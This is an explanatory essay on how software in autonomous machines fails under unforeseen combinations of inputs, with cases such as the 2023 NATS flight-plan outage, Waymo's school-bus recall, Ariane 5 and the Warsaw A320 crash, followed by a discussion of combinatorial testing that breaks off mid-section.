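# Unpredictable failures of software under unanticipated input combinations, and what they mean for trust in autonomous machines

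## What is an unanticipated input, and why are there so many?

An unanticipated input is a set of circumstances that arises when a program is in use and for which its designers did not decide, or did not check, what the program should do. Software engineers have long worried about such inputs because a program can run correctly for years and then do harm the first time an unusual set of circumstances occurs, even though every part of it is working. Regulators and buyers now share the worry because software steers cars, aims weapons and moves robots through public places without a person approving each move.

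### Inputs, faults and gaps

An input combination is the whole set of values, conditions and earlier events that a program has to handle at one moment, so "input" here covers more than what a person types or a sensor reads. For example, when a nurse taps "send to ward 6" on the screen of a robot that carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital, what the robot does next depends on the tap, what its cameras detect at that moment, and what the program has stored, such as the map, the battery level and a note that the tray is already full. The order of earlier events also matters. If the nurse cancels a delivery and then requests it again, the robot sets off, but if she makes the same two taps in the opposite order, it stays parked.

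Engineers also distinguish a flaw in a system from the misbehaviour it causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three widely used terms for this. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect internal state, and a failure is the event in which the system stops giving its users correct service. Suppose an installer enters the width of a lift door as 40, meaning inches, where the program expects centimetres. This fault can lie dormant for years if the robot never uses that lift. When the robot first tries to use it, the program calculates that the door is too narrow (the error), the robot does not enter (the failure), and the blood sample it is carrying spoils.

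Software can fail even when its code has no flaw. People test software, or prove it correct, against a specification, which states what the software is supposed to do. Suppose the hospital's specification requires the robot to leave medicines at the ward desk, and nobody considered that the desk might be unstaffed at night. The robot then leaves a box of opioids on an unattended counter, exactly as the specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure, even though it comes from a gap in the specification, because they judge a system by its purpose and not by the written description of that purpose. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Tests that compare the robot's behaviour with the specification would not catch it, because the two match.

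### Four kinds of unanticipated input

The same robot can meet at least four kinds of trouble, and they call for different remedies.

An invalid value is the easiest kind of unanticipated input to handle. If the scale under the tray comes loose, it might report a load of minus three kilograms. No load can have a negative weight, so a program that compares every reading with its possible range will catch the error. Such checks take little work, but somebody still has to write them.

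A valid but rare value gets past any range check. A nurse puts a one-page prescription on the robot's tray, and the scale reads zero, which is correct to the nearest gram or so. The programmer had used zero to mean an empty tray, so the robot returns to its dock. To prevent this, someone has to think of the single sheet of paper, or at least test the lowest possible reading.

Other unanticipated inputs are rare combinations of ordinary values. The lift breaks down every few weeks, and the robot is programmed to wait by the doors when it does. The robot's battery runs low every day, which makes it drop everything and go to the charger. Both rules are sensible, and both worked when engineers tested them separately. But when the battery runs low while the lift is out and the charger is on another floor, the robot waits by the doors until its battery is flat. This is an interaction failure, a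 failure that appears only when two or more conditions hold together and each is harmless alone.

Last, the robot may meet a situation its designers never conceived of. During an outbreak, the staff hang a sheet of clear plastic across a corridor to make an isolation area. The program has categories for walls, doors, people and trolleys, but none for a transparent barrier or for air that has to stay on one side of it. The camera picks up an empty corridor, so the robot drives through the sheet. Testing every combination of the conditions the designers had listed would not have found this failure, because the list did not include such a barrier.

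An unanticipated input is one the designers did not foresee, even if they could have. In 2022 the participants in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines* discussed a program that gave moral advice. Its makers had added disclaimers after people found that quite simple keywords could trigger bad answers. One speaker said that anyone who knew the history of the field would be flabbergasted that the makers had not seen this coming. Some unanticipated inputs are oversights that more care would remove, but it is harder to say how many would remain after all reasonable care.

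### The arithmetic of combinations

Suppose that the robot's behaviour depends on twenty conditions (battery level, floor, state of the lift, lighting, crowding and so on) and that each can take five values. This is a modest description of a hospital. The number of combinations is

5^20 = 95,367,431,640,625

or about 9.5 × 10^13. A computer that simulates a thousand of them every second needs 9.5 × 10^10 seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the job takes some 3,000 years.

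Faster computers help less than one would hope, because each new condition multiplies the number of tests by five, and adding a second computer only halves the time they take. At a billion tests a second, the twenty conditions take little more than a day to test. Ten more conditions raise the total to 9.3 × 10^20 tests, which would take nearly 30,000 years at the same speed.

These figures don't include the order of earlier events. If ten events can come before the test in any order, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and each may leave the program with a different stored state. Testing them all would take about 11 billion years instead of the original 3,000.

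Most of these combinations make no difference to what the robot does, and testers can cover many of the important ones with far fewer tests. Still, the figures show that nobody has checked every case in a large system.

Many of the cases nobody looked at are improbable individually, but together they are common enough to matter. Suppose each of the twenty conditions takes an unusual value one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Then any three particular conditions are unusual together one time in a million. But there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of twenty, and the chance that at least three are unusual at once is about one in a thousand. A fleet of robots that makes 100,000 deliveries a day would start about a hundred of them with at least three unusual conditions. Assuming independence is also generous, because one event can make several conditions unusual at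 once. A power cut, for example, stops the lifts, dims the lights and fills the corridors with people in the same minute.

The sums cover only conditions that somebody thought to list. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue that the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot clearly cannot predict everything it may encounter. One of their reasons is the exponential number of combinations. Others are that people will invent new objects after the machine ships, that successful machines end up in places their developers never studied, and that attackers deliberately look for whatever the developers missed. They add that developers sometimes leave out an unlikely event to save time and money, and rely on someone nearby to help. A regulator could forbid that last choice, but no budget allows a designer to test a robot against an object that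 does not exist yet.

### Why autonomy raises the stakes

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or weapon that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, similarly defines autonomy as the ability to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods once switched on, at least in some areas of operation. It says that the actions of a machine that is autonomous in this sense may still be determined. The program may fix exactly what the machine will do in given circumstances, but nobody has worked out what it will do in all of them or knows which ones will come up.

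Ordinary software also receives unanticipated inputs, but two things usually limit the harm. A payroll program receives its data through a form that somebody designed, so the range of possible inputs is narrow, and a clerk can catch an absurd payslip before the money goes out. The hospital robot has neither protection. A corridor doesn't restrict what the robot can encounter the way a form restricts data, and the robot will have crossed the plastic sheet by the time anyone notices it. Human review can't simply be added, either. Lin and colleagues observe that if soldiers must monitor each action of a military robot as it occurs, they may lose the speed for which they wanted the robot.

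One can limit the conditions the machine has to handle. The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a machine is approved to work. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain". Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or by the maker, that a system meets the requirements for use, and it normally applies to a stated domain.

Wallach and Allen (2008), two philosophers of machine ethics, considered keeping robots in what they called "stupid situations", where machines would never make a decision whose consequences people could not predict. They thought this strategy was extremely unlikely to succeed. Engineers were already building systems they could not always predict, and customers wanted machines that did more, so the strategy would have meant halting development at once.

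That claim is about markets, not engineering, and it is too hasty. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* neglects alternatives to autonomy, and gave the lift as an example. A lift is in effect a driverless train, but it runs in a closed vertical shaft, so it never has to choose whom to hit. Factories and mines likewise keep most people away from their robots. Keeping people out of the machine's way works where the owner will accept a machine that does little. It helps less with a car on a public street, which is meant to go where other people are.

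### How the worry entered robot ethics

Engineers commonly discover that they cannot predict how a system will act in a new situation, according to *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). The paper attributes this to how people build complex machines. Hundreds of engineers contribute and different companies and teams make the parts, so there may be no person or group who fully understands how the whole system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs.

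In one of their examples, Allen drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until close to the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged the account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home and no trail of earlier purchases led up to it. The card and the customer were both legitimate, and only the combination of circumstances was odd. A telephone call fixed the problem because a human agent at the company could listen to the story and remove the flag.

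Two years later, Wallach and Allen wrote in a darker tone that it was only a matter of time until a computer or robot made a decision that caused a human disaster, most likely in circumstances its designers could not predict. *Moral Machines* predicts such a catastrophe within a few years, according to Beavers's review. In the book's imagined example, as retold in Yale Scientific's review, blackouts spread along the US East Coast on a day in 2012. National screening software treats them as possible terrorism and goes to its highest alert, airports lock down, planes have to land, and two of them collide in the confusion, though every program follows its rules. The story is not evidence, but it shows the kind of event Wallach and Allen had in mind. Their 2008 post includes only one lethal accident, in which a South African robotic cannon killed nine soldiers in October 2007, and gives no cause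 for it.

Lin and colleagues gave the problem its fullest statement. They grant that for a robot in a very limited setting, the designers may be able to work out every option it will face and program the right response to each. They call such a robot "operationally moral": its good behaviour is entirely the work of the people who designed and deployed it. For many robots they think this will not be enough, and they give three grounds:

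- Robots are becoming more autonomous.
- Robots will meet influences that their designers could not anticipate, either because the environment is complex or because someone uses the robot in a setting for which nobody designed it.
- The technology is so complex that engineers cannot predict how a robot will behave under a new set of inputs.

The last two points are easy to confuse, but one is about gaps in our knowledge of the world and the other is about gaps in our knowledge of the machine. An engineer could have a complete list of everything that happens in hospitals and still not know what the program would do in each case.

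The study later applies this to certification. It says that developers already test robots, but that certifying any robot as free of errors remains difficult or impossible, because a battlefield is less orderly than a test site and the software may run to millions of lines. It still recommends rigorous testing and a gradual rollout.

These statements deserve less weight than their number suggests. Lin and colleagues credit Wallach and Allen for much of their discussion of programming morality, and Wallach and Allen also wrote the 2006 article with Smit, so the three sources are closer to one independent source than to three. None of these passages measures how often unforeseen inputs cause harm. Marron and colleagues agree with them and offer better support because they come to the question from software engineering, although they too argue from general considerations and not from failure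 data.

### The argument

Put together, the case for caution runs like this:

1. An autonomous machine can meet far more input combinations than anyone can examine one by one.
2. Some combinations that nobody examined will occur in use.
3. In some of those, the machine will do something harmful.
4. No person reviews the action first, so the harm comes before the correction.
5. Therefore the confidence that anyone can have in the machine before deployment is limited.

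The arithmetic strongly supports the first two steps. People can reasonably disagree about the third, because a designer can fail to predict a situation and still have built a machine that copes with it. Marron and colleagues think machines can often do this, as people do. They cite drivers in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave on the road and turned round, presumably without having planned for one. They suggest giving machines similarly broad rules, such as slowing down when their sensor readings don't make sense. This is a good idea, but somebody must define in advance which readings those are, and they would not include the image of a clear plastic sheet that looks like an empty corridor on camera.

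The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because limited confidence can still be high confidence. Lin and colleagues want a robot that performs better than human soldiers, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, and they do not require it to be perfect. A robot could meet that goal while still occasionally failing on inputs that nobody foresaw. A buyer who accepts this standard needs to know how often the machine will fail and how badly, and the number of untested combinations, however large, does not measure either.

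## How can parts that each behave sensibly fail together?

Parts that each behave sensibly can fail together when one relies on a condition that neither the other parts nor the outside world guarantees. Designers seldom write such assumptions down, because they nearly always hold. In several cases, though, investigators or manufacturers have described a failure in enough detail to show which rule each part followed, what assumption it depended on, and which combination of circumstances made that assumption false.

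### One flight plan stops the system

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, the program that reads flight plans for NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, shut itself down. Staff had to type the plans in by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the program handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). In its own final report, NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

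The flight plan that caused the trouble was valid. The airline French Bee had filed it for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route, and identifies each by a short code. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, accepted the plan, converted it to a European format and added more waypoints, as it normally does. The message that reached NATS at 08:32 therefore contained both the airline's original list of waypoints and a longer list with Eurocontrol's additions.

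The NATS program, called FPRSA-R, has to extract the UK part of each route for the controllers. For this flight it went through these steps:

1. In the long list, it identified the point where the flight would enter UK airspace (APSOV) and the point where it would leave (SITET).
2. It searched the original list from the beginning for APSOV, and found it.
3. It searched the original list backwards from the end for SITET. This point was missing, because Eurocontrol had added it. Airlines don't have to include an exit point, so the program had a rule for such cases: take the next point after the exit in the long list and look for that instead.
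4. The next point was ETRAT, which was also missing from the original list.
5. The one after that was DVL, the code for Deauville in Normandy. The original list did contain a DVL, so the program accepted it as the exit.

But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville, and the aircraft would pass it hours before reaching the UK. The program therefore calculated that the flight left UK airspace before entering it. No route can do that, so the program raised a critical exception, an error it does not try to recover from, and disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers wrong data. A backup on separate hardware took over, applied the same logic to the same plan, and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

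NATS lists six conditions that had to hold together:

- The route contains two waypoints with the same code.
- Both lie outside UK airspace, one on either side of it.
- One of them is near enough to the UK exit point for the search to reach it.
- The airline's original list includes the first of the two.
- The original list does not include the second, the one near the exit.
- The original list does not include the actual exit point.

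If any one of the six circumstances had been absent, the program would have processed the plan normally, so the failure came from their interaction. Multiplying six small probabilities wouldn't show that the event was almost impossible, because the circumstances aren't independent and their number depends partly on how they are grouped. The CAA panel sorts them into four conditions. Eurocontrol's additions make the long list of points considerably longer than the original, so a point near the exit will often appear in the long list but not the original. Better evidence of rarity is that the program had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting this combination. The same flight had run on other days without trouble because its exact track varied.

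The search relied on each code referring to the same place in both lists. People in aviation knew that codes are not unique, and the panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. International standards keep duplicates far apart, which helps a person who might confuse two nearby points but does not help a program that compares only letters. The spacing even contributed to this failure, since two neighbouring points could not have been on opposite sides of the UK.

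Shutting down is also sensible if the program may be sending out wrong data and someone can quickly find out why. Here only one plan caused the trouble, and nobody could find it. The log recorded when the program had stopped but did not identify the plan. Engineers restarted the software and then the hardware, but neither helped because the program kept receiving the same message. They had paused one queue of messages and didn't know that others were pending outside it. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Comsoft, at 12:39, and by 12:58 Comsoft had told an operator how to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

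NATS considers the shutdown correct behaviour, but concedes that it would have been better for the program to set aside the one flight plan and keep running, if it could have confirmed that this was safe.

### A school bus that is also a priority vehicle

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programmed its cars to do this and to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A good human driver follows both rules. But both apply to a school bus at once, so a car may have to stay still for the bus and also move out of its way.

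The two rules caused no known trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. It released the new version on 20 August 2025, and most of the cars received it in mid-September. Waymo describes what followed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. They then moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

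The software already contained the rule about priority vehicles. The rule had been harmless around school buses only because the old prediction method did not indicate that a car waiting at one was in the way. Nobody seems to have recorded that the rule's safety depended on this. An engineer who checked whether the new method predicted traffic better could have found that it did and still missed the effect on buses.

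The first event that Waymo traced to this cause was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day, in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, drove around the front of it near students who were getting off, and continued down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation because of the Atlanta incident, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, according to the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* by Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office. In one case, the student who had just crossed was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

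Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of such events had risen. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The update added the missing order of priority, so a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying still for a school bus.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026 because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, but at least one had a different cause from the recalled defect. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus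 Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

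Asking a person when the software is unsure is also a sensible rule. It helps only if the person's answer is better than the car's own cautious default, and that morning the answer was worse.

### A rocket, an airliner, two ventilators and a police officer

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the board of inquiry's report, states that the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996, broke up and exploded. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its position and motion, came from Ariane 4, where it had flown on 57 successful launches, according to Furniss, an aviation journalist who covered the inquiry. One of the system's functions aligned the instruments before launch, and on Ariane 4 it had to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 did not need this function after lift-off, but the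 engineers kept the old timing so that both rockets would have the same software, according to the technology site BTW Media.

During those seconds the function, which the rocket no longer needed, converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 built up horizontal speed slowly enough for the result to fit. Ariane 5 flew a different path, with a much higher horizontal speed early on, and the number became too large. The specification required the processor to shut down after such an error. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the official summary of the findings, reports that the two inertial units failed simultaneously, which left the rocket without guidance.

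The accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 began with a sensible safety rule. Airliners slow down on the runway with the help of reverse thrust and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Either can bring an aircraft down if it operates in flight, so Airbus programmed the A320 to allow them only after landing. The software had to infer from measurements that the aircraft had landed. It released the spoilers if both main landing legs were carrying enough weight or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released reverse thrust only if both legs were carrying weight.

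The crew of a Lufthansa A320 expected a crosswind and gusts, so they came in fast with one wing low, as pilots do in such conditions. The right leg touched the runway about nine seconds before the left, and the runway was so wet that the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground, but neither measurement showed it, and the software withheld the spoilers and the reverse thrust. The A320 ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The landing logic wasn't the only cause, and the nine-second delay might have done no harm if the aircraft hadn't also touched down late, too fast and with a tailwind.

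A much smaller example is a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Fögen and Lichter's *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* quotes it as a failure that depends on exactly two conditions. The example comes from Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, which analysed 15 years of recalls over software failures that had caused no death or injury. It is sensible for a ventilator to adjust for altitude and to allow a low flow. Neither setting is unusual, since 0 metres is correct for any hospital at sea level. The quoted description gives only the trigger, so we can only guess at the hidden assumption, which was perhaps that a certain value in the calculation would never be that small.

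More recent ventilators have failed in a similar way. The recall notice *bellavista 1000 and 1000e Series Ventilators by Vyaire Medical* describes machines that could stop ventilating if they ran software version 6.0.1600.0 or later and had a data port set to "HL7", a format for exchanging medical records. With that combination, two tasks could conflict over memory. A hospital that connected its ventilators to its records system would have had no reason to think this would affect how they pumped air.

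In the last case, on 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. A Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies (2026), a car news site, takes these details from Waymo's account in recall filing 26E087. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a briefer outline of the same events and adds that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

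Obeying an officer and moving off when the way is clear are both good rules, but together they work only while the officer stays in view or the software retains the signal. AutoSpies concludes that the car forgot the officer's instruction. This is plausible, but the events also fit a program that never stored the instruction and waited only because an officer was in front of the car. In either case, the software had no record of the instruction to wait when the car moved off.

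### Five recurring mechanisms

Although a rocket has little in common with a ventilator, the same few mechanisms account for most of these failures:

- Engineers reuse a part in a setting that breaks its assumptions. Ariane 5 is the plainest example. The inertial system's 57 successful launches justified confidence in it for flights like those of Ariane 4, but the specification for its use on the new rocket left out the new trajectory, so the people who worked from that document had nothing to compare with the old limits.
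- Two rules demand opposite actions, and nobody has decided which comes first. The school buses exposed a conflict of this kind, and so did the hospital robot that waited by a broken lift until its battery was flat. Wrong priorities were also part of Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for cars that drove into freeway construction zones.
- A program measures one thing as a substitute for another, and the two come apart. At Warsaw the weight on the legs and the speed of the wheels stood in for being on the ground. In the flight plan, three letters stood in for a place.
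- A program lacks a fact about the past that it still needs. Sensors report only what is present now, so an instruction from someone who is no longer visible exists for the car only if the software keeps it.
- A change in one part alters what another part receives. Waymo's new prediction method did this to the rule about priority vehicles. On Ariane 5, the part that changed was the rocket itself.

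Substitute measurements deserve particular suspicion because they can fail exactly when they matter most. At Warsaw, the water that stopped the wheels from turning also made the runway slippery, and an aircraft most needs its spoilers and reverse thrust on a slippery runway. Even a measurement that is right 99.9% of the time can be unsafe to rely on, because the condition that makes it wrong may also create the danger.

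In several of the cases, the failure required more than one mechanism. The conflict between Waymo's two rules did no known harm until the prediction method changed, so it was what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault. Reviewers could have prevented the failure either by ranking the rules or by checking what else depended on the predictions. Checking the dependencies is harder to organise, because a review of an update naturally concentrates on the part being changed, and here the failure appeared in another part.

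### Would more care have caught them?

A sceptic could reply that these are ordinary bugs, which more careful programmers or testers would have found. Jean-Marie Luton, the head of the European Space Agency in 1996, took this view of the Ariane 5 failure. "Somebody should have found the error," Furniss quotes him as saying.

The sceptic is right that people could have known about all of these combinations, since none depended on a fact that was unavailable at the time. They differ in how much work it would have taken to find them.

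The first ventilator's failure would have been the easiest to catch. Testing every combination of the two settings' lowest and highest values would have taken four tests, including one with an altitude of 0 and the lowest flow. The machine "could" fail in that state, so a single trial might have missed the failure, but repeating the test a few times would have taken little effort.

Catching the Ariane 5 fault before launch would have taken more work, though nothing extraordinary. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation, so the same simulation before the launch would have revealed it. The engineers had the new trajectory, but their tests of the complete system used simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units, according to BTW Media, so the conversion never ran with Ariane 5's numbers. Calling this a bug is slightly misleading, since the conversion was safe on the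 rocket it was written for. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. Furniss reported that the changes that followed the accident could cost up to $320 million.

The flight plan is the most instructive case because NATS argues that the combination was extremely difficult to predict and that nobody can test every combination in a complex system. The second claim is true, but the first is hard to reconcile with the company's own findings. Early in the project, NATS wrote a guide to how the program should extract the UK part of a route, and one step in it would have dealt with the problem. The manufacturer acknowledges that it missed this step when it wrote the code. NATS had not made each step a formal requirement, so no test had to check for the missed one. The formal tests checked the program's overall output using large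 volumes of historic and simulated plans, and no historic plan could have contained a combination that had never occurred.

So somebody had foreseen the problem, at least in general terms, and the knowledge was lost between two companies. Although this was a failure of care, a more careful programmer at either company could not easily have noticed it alone.

The school-bus defect was not especially rare. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, by NHTSA's figure, so the 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November amount to roughly one every 1.2 million miles. The true violation rate was higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. Simulating school-bus stops on each new release might have caught the defect, if the simulations included the traffic that led the car to calculate that it was in the way. That would be practical for school buses but much harder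 for every rule. A car with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs of them, and although most pairs can never conflict, somebody has to work out which ones can.

The circumstances at the intersection with the officer were easy to foresee, since passing vehicles hide people at any busy junction, but the remedy was not so simple. A car that remembers a signal to stop also needs a rule for when the signal lapses, or it will keep waiting after the officer has left. Whoever writes that rule has to assume something about how officers behave, and that assumption may also be false.

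Warsaw is the hardest case for the sceptic. Airbus's designers knew that aircraft sometimes land on one leg and that wheels sometimes slide on water, and they had allowed either of two signs of a landing to enable the spoilers. Looser conditions would have made the spoilers or reverse thrust more likely to operate in the air. More care could have produced a better compromise, but no rule could have been right in every landing as long as the software had to infer the landing from indirect signs.

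These verdicts all benefit from hindsight. An investigator already knows which combination did the damage, while the designer had to choose what to test from a huge number of combinations that looked equally unremarkable. The work needed for prevention should therefore include all the tests a team would have had to run before it found the fault, not just the one that would have found it. Waymo's experience after its recall also suggests that prevention is harder than it looks in hindsight. By then the company knew precisely which outcome it had to prevent, and a regulator was pressing it to do so, but its cars still passed school buses.

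Even so, prevention is easier than NATS makes it sound, because a designer doesn't always have to examine combinations one at a time. The rule "a flight must leave UK airspace after it enters" holds for every flight, whichever waypoints it uses. A search that applied this rule would have stopped looking for an exit once it had worked back to the entry point, APSOV, and would never have reached North Dakota. Nobody would have needed to think of Deauville, or even of duplicate codes. Similarly, the rule "a number must fit the space reserved for it" would have covered Ariane 5 without anyone having to forecast its trajectory, though the engineers would still have had to decide what the rocket should do when a number did not fit.

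General rules of this kind are the best answer to the claim that such failures are unforeseeable. They are easy to state for lists and numbers, but it is much harder to state a rule for when a car should treat a hidden officer's signal as expired. The six main cases can't show how many failures are of the easy kind, because they were chosen for their detailed documentation, and failures that somebody managed to explain are probably the ones with the clearest causes.

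## Can testing cover the combinations that matter?

Bug databases show roughly how many conditions it takes to cause a typical failure, which a handful of well-documented accidents can't, and they provide the best argument for optimism about testing. Starting in 1999, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, studied failure reports for several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure. Most failures required one or two, and none required more than six. If that is true of software in general, a tester can skip most of the 95 trillion combinations facing the hospital robot and try only a few conditions at a time, which takes surprisingly few tests.

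I would put it this way: the argument is good for ordinary software and much weaker for robots, though not worthless.

The difference lies in what a tester has to know before the counting can start.

### Most failures need one or two conditions

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. They counted the conditions that had to combine to cause each failure, so a microwave oven that fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes would count as two. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server.

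*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide for testers, adds two more kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA database | Browser | Web server | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 29 | 42 | 17 | not reported |
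| 2 | 97 | 93 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 | | | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | | | 100 | 100 | | |

The medical column comes from 109 recalls, including the ventilator that could fail when its altitude was set to 0 and the flow was low. Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software, so that column is weaker evidence about the mistakes programmers make.

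Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, added more collections, including one for the MySQL database, and still found no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* refers to thousands of failure reports, again with none that needed more than six.

A likely reason is that programmers write simple decisions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, the points where data determine what a program does next. About 74% of them depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer, although one depended on 19. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) uses a model based on the distribution of such branches and the share of combinations that testing encounters. The model closely reproduced the observed percentages.

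### Thirteen tests instead of 1,024

Testers exploit this pattern with a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* factors appears at least once. Here is a small one for three switches and *t* = 2:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on. Three switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover every combination for every pair of switches, because each test covers three pairs at once. None of the four tests has all three switches on, so they will miss a failure that occurs only in that setting.

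The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten on/off settings give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten settings, and each trio has eight possible patterns, so testing every trio means covering 960 patterns. Each test covers 120 of them, one per trio. Eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped, and in practice 13 tests cover all 960.

For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

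*v*^*t* × log *n*

Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the exact minimum for covering pairs of on/off settings. *N* tests can cover as many settings as there are ways to choose *N*/2 things (rounded up) from *N* − 1, so six tests are enough for ten settings and ten tests for 126. A system with 34 switches has 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests cover every group of three switches and 85 cover every group of four.

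Raising *t* greatly increases the number of tests needed. Kuhn's example is a set of nine Android phone settings with 172,800 combinations. Covering pairs takes 29 tests, trios 137, groups of four 625, groups of five 2,532 and groups of six 9,168. More values per factor also require many more tests. For seven factors taken four at a time, the best arrays in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) had 27 tests with two values per factor and 1,148 with five.

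The hospital robot had twenty conditions with five values each. Covering every combination of values for any four conditions takes at least 5^4 = 625 tests, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that a real array may need two or three times the minimum, or up to about 2,000 tests. The computer that would have needed 3,000 years to simulate every combination of all twenty conditions could run these tests in about two seconds.

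The method has also done well in trials. Students at the University of Texas at Dallas retested four software packages from a subway control system. The company's 438 tests had found seven bugs, and the students' 296 tests found 22, though they missed one of the original seven. In another trial, NIST already had results from more than 36,000 exhaustive tests of how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks. An array of 1,818 tests covering groups of four found all 72 failures. Arrays covering pairs and trios each found 27, so a tester who stopped after seeing no improvement from pairs to trios would have missed most of the failures.

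Random testing can come close, however. Kuhn describes a search for network settings that make a simulated network seize up. An array of 752 tests found 14 such settings, while 752 random tests found 10 to 13 on average. An array of 161 tests had no advantage over random testing.

### Why the result transfers badly to robots

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds "within reason!", a qualification that matters a great deal for robots.

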